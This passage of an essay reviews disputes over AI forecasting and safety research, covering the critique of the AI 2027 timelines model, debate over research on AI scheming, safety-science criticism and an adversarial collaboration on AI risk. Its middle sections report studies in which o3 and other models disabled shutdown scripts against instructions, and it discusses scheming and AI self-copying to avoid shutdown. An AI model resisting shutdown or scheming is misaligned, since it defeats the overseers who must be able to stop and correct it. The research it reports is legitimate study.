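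The simpler of the model's two versions extended a trend that METR had measured. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, in this case 80%. In early 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about 15 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Kokotajlo's group put a 45% chance on growth continuing to accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

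### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. The main technical objection concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T and so on. Together they take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first doubling. The group's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the formula makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, in late 2028, and gives no meaningful answer beyond that date.

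The date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 250 working hours. Starting from 15 minutes, that takes ten doublings, or 29 months on this curve. If AI instead starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, it needs 46 doublings, but these take just under 45 months, so the superhuman coder arrives only about 15 months later. The forecast therefore makes hardly any use of the evidence about what AI can do today.

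Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied at length in December 2025. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. This deals with the case of a nanosecond starting horizon, because if each doubling had always taken 10% less time than the one before, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

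But even after the reply, the forecast still depends on two uncertain numbers, the length of the current doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, in 2032. The rate could not be determined from METR's eleven data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique included six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and their predictions for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the group's own blog.

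The group therefore defended the accelerating curve mainly with theory. If an AI can do every task people can do, however long, its horizon is infinite by definition. To reach infinity in a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. METR's researchers had made the same argument. The group added that very long tasks reuse a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need to learn little more for a two-year one.

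The first argument is sound if such an AI is ever built, but it does not establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Eli Lifland, who built the model with a colleague, tried to estimate the strength from his own programming experience. One comparison of short and long projects implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, and another implied 30%. At 7%, all the remaining doublings together take about 14 times as long as the next one, and at 30% they take about three times as long. He kept a value near 7%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly, and said he was highly uncertain.

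### What the group conceded

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment, thanking titotal and promising to correct several mistakes. They paid a $500 reward, but wrote that the critique was not strong enough to change their overall median significantly. Lifland later amended the comment to say that it plausibly would.

The most important mistake concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The group put this multiplier at about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the program took the geometric mean:

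√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

titotal ran the model backwards and found that it put the multiplier for 2022 at about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the *gain*, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With further corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

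The group also apologised for a graph it had promoted as its prediction. The curve did not come from the model, and the code that drew it had a bug of its own. The group pointed out that the model's real curve rose more slowly at first, so plotting new results against that curve would have made them look like even stronger support for short timelines.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a rebuilt version published at the end of December 2025, put the median arrival date of a superhuman coder five years later than the original model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it becomes superhuman. The bug explains part of that, but the group had also assumed, without noticing, that software progress would not get harder over time. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new parameter values, slower expected growth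 in computing power and staff, and the computing that experiments require. Most of the correction therefore came from the group's own rethinking, although the critique had given it a reason to re-examine the model.

The forecasts later moved the other way. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a somewhat lower milestone, had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising in both directions is some evidence that the group was not just defending a date it had already chosen.

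The group did keep the accelerating curve, and by December it thought the 45% weight it had given the curve was too low. It gave reasons that addressed the objection, which distinguishes this case from the earlier cases of resistance. But those reasons have not yet passed a test, so it is not clear that rejecting the objection was justified. Kokotajlo himself admitted he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

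### How much the model mattered

The discussion also showed that the model mattered less than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo explained that the date in the story had first come from his own estimate, and that the model served mostly to check whether it was plausible. His median had moved to 2028 before publication, but rewriting the story would have taken too long. Hundreds of people reviewed the story, but few looked at the model, which took perhaps 5% as much work, and none raised titotal's objections.

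This weakens the critique as an argument against the story, because errors in the model need not undermine a belief that did not come from it. But it strengthens the complaint about presentation, because readers who saw simulations and probability curves could reasonably think that the dates came from them, much as readers of the collider reports thought that the numerical bounds had established safety. The group denied overclaiming but added a notice that its forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

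titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would hold up however AI develops. The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid assuming something. A student who ignores AI when choosing law school is betting that it will not replace lawyers soon, while one who thinks there is a 10% chance of regretting the degree can weigh that against the benefits. It called its model one of the best available and invited others to improve on it, which is close to Kuhn's point about replacements. The reply works against anyone who would refuse to think about dates at all. It does not show that a complicated model deserves more trust than a simple extension of METR's trend, which is also a forecast and needs fewer guesses.

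### The argument over tone

titotal's title called the models "bad". Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, objected that the word was an attempt to lower the forecast's prestige among people who would read no further. They thought a title should say what was wrong. Others found this a double standard. *AI 2027* had itself used a gripping story and a publicity campaign to win attention, and the critique was a long technical document whose criticisms were too varied to fit into a title.

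The second group had the better case because the critique gave specific reasons for the verdict in its title. Either way, the complaint did not replace an answer on the merits. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland said that titotal had made some good points, which had led to changes in the model, but that the critique was too dismissive of the value of such work. He was more disappointed that so few people had responded to the story with good work of their own.

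### Scheming and the language of apes

AI researchers say a model is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so they had no obvious reason to play down the subject.

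In the best-known story from the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she might have noticed water and then a bird, and one observation isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but after studying video recordings he concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

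Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They warned against reading human traits into models and relying too heavily on anecdotes and description, and they thought the ape research had also lacked a strong theory. Without a theory of what scheming would look like, and how it would differ from confusion or role-play, a researcher can count almost any alarming transcript as scheming.

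In an experiment the same year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it finished a task, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported this behaviour. The model might have been trying to preserve itself, or it might have received two conflicting instructions and given priority to the task. When the researchers added a clear statement that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped interfering, which favoured the second explanation.

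Defenders of the anecdotes, however, reasonably reply that one verified case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, which is often what a safety tester wants to know. Some behaviour is also too rare to study in an ordinary experiment, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found by searching its records. A single case does not show how common the behaviour is or why it happened, so researchers need comparisons to answer those questions.

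Some later work did make such comparisons. In September 2025 Palisade published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which varied how clearly the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, where the instruction appeared and whether the wording suggested self-preservation. All three affected the models' behavior. But some models interfered even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, in one condition up to 97% of the time, so confusion over conflicting instructions did not fully explain the resistance. The change in method can't be credited to *Lessons from a Chimp* alone, since the DeepMind researchers had published a direct challenge in the same month as that paper.

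### The charge of ignoring safety science

Another group of critics thinks AI safety researchers have overlooked most of what engineers already know about accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and commercial pressures. Researchers who test a model for bias, resistance to attack or "alignment" with human intentions are testing one component, which can pass every test and still be part of a dangerous system.

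One example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but they did not see that predicting costs had introduced it, a problem that more accurate predictions would not have fixed.

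They also describe how Silicon Valley Bank resisted its own risk assessment. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could endanger its bond holdings. The bank then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In Rayner's terms this was displacement, because managers had changed the model instead of addressing the danger.

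Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from such cases about organisational problems, including permanent haste, a culture that punishes bad news and the habit of blaming the last person who could have prevented an accident. They also accuse the movement concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, of operating "in ways that ignore the lessons of safety science". They reject the idea of risk "from AI", especially when it concerns hypothetical inventions and draws attention away from systems already in use.

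The best response accepts the lessons of traditional safety engineering but disputes the charge that AI researchers consider AI too novel for its methods. The critics cite Dan Hendrycks as one such researcher, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which he published with Mantas Mazeika in 2022, begins with established ideas from hazard analysis and systems safety and applies them to existential risk. Researchers in another branch of the field, AI control, assume that a model may be untrustworthy and study how the system around it can keep it from doing harm through monitoring and restricted access.

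The main examples in existing safety science are accidents that investigators could study afterwards, but a society cannot learn this way from a disaster it does not survive. AI models, unlike valves, may also be able to tell when they are being tested, in which case researchers have to study the model itself as well as the organisation using it. This problem is not wholly new, since banks and computer-security teams have long dealt with people who hide their intentions, but standard accident analysis does not solve it.

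Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. The missing biological-weapons filters at Anthropic were an organisational failure of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe, and no test of the model would have found it. The Hugging Face break-in was a real incident in which the models' own behaviour mattered, so concern about what models might do is not purely speculative.

Kroll and colleagues say they do not dismiss technical work, and their advice about critics applies to everyone in this dispute. They want organisations to employ "curmudgeons" who look for the worst case. But they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality. Critics also need information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The critic titotal had no official role but had the model's code, the forecasters'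 attention and a public audience, which may explain why the critique achieved more than many formal reviews.

### When opponents talk for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to measure how often people change their minds, which individual disputes cannot show. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out an inquiry together. The Institute's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, found that specialists were much more worried about AI than "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events.

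In April and May 2023, a project brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The concerned group consisted of specialists, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, talked with a moderator and tried to explain why they disagreed. The typical specialist spent about 31 hours on the project and the typical superforecaster about 80.

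| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | about 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | about 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. An example on the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* code page shows how the scoring worked. Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the question has no value as a crux for her. If an attack would raise her estimate to 9%, the absence of an attack would have to lower her estimate to about 1.9%, and learning the answer would change it by 1.8 percentage points on average.

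One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after 2030, or how to weigh different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely catastrophes happen, while concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments about powerful AI.

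The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts were closer over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over that period, including a collapse in population or well-being, the median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The sceptics could evidently imagine AI doing enormous harm, but they expected it to take much longer.

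### Whether researchers know the arguments

The participants in that project were unusual because they had spent weeks studying the other side's case. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas.

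Safety advocates can fairly conclude that many of their colleagues have never encountered their arguments, rather than rejected them, although some researchers may know the idea without the name. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey also does not show that explaining the arguments would persuade anyone, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The superforecasters knew the arguments well after 80 hours and still put the risk near one in a thousand.

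### What small movement can show

Measuring changes in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. An argument that ought to double the odds of catastrophe should move someone at 25% to 40%, a rise of 15 points, but someone at 0.1% only to 0.2%, a rise of 0.1 points. In the study, the sceptics raised their odds by about a fifth and the concerned group cut theirs by a quarter, so both moved by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end.

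People with different background beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence without anyone ignoring an argument. In the debate over AI timelines, for example, two people may expect the same test scores from future AI but disagree about when it will match humans, because one of them considers what the tests measure less important. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up. A surprising score would then change one person's views much more than the other's, without either making a mistake in logic.

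In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. A sceptic can consistently say that solving olympiad problems has little to do with destroying humanity. But anyone who gives this explanation after each surprise can keep the same belief whatever happens, so they need to name a result that would count as evidence against it, preferably in advance.

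The adversarial collaboration asked its participants to do exactly that, so "resistance" is a poor description of their behaviour in 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits. A harder test comes when the evidence on a crux arrives. Concerned participants could see METR's finding about small rogue deployments as half of the answer they expected, and sceptics could point out that the agents could not have made those deployments very hard to stop. To tell resistance from honest disagreement, participants would have to apply the wording they agreed on in 2023 and the change in probability they each wrote beside it.
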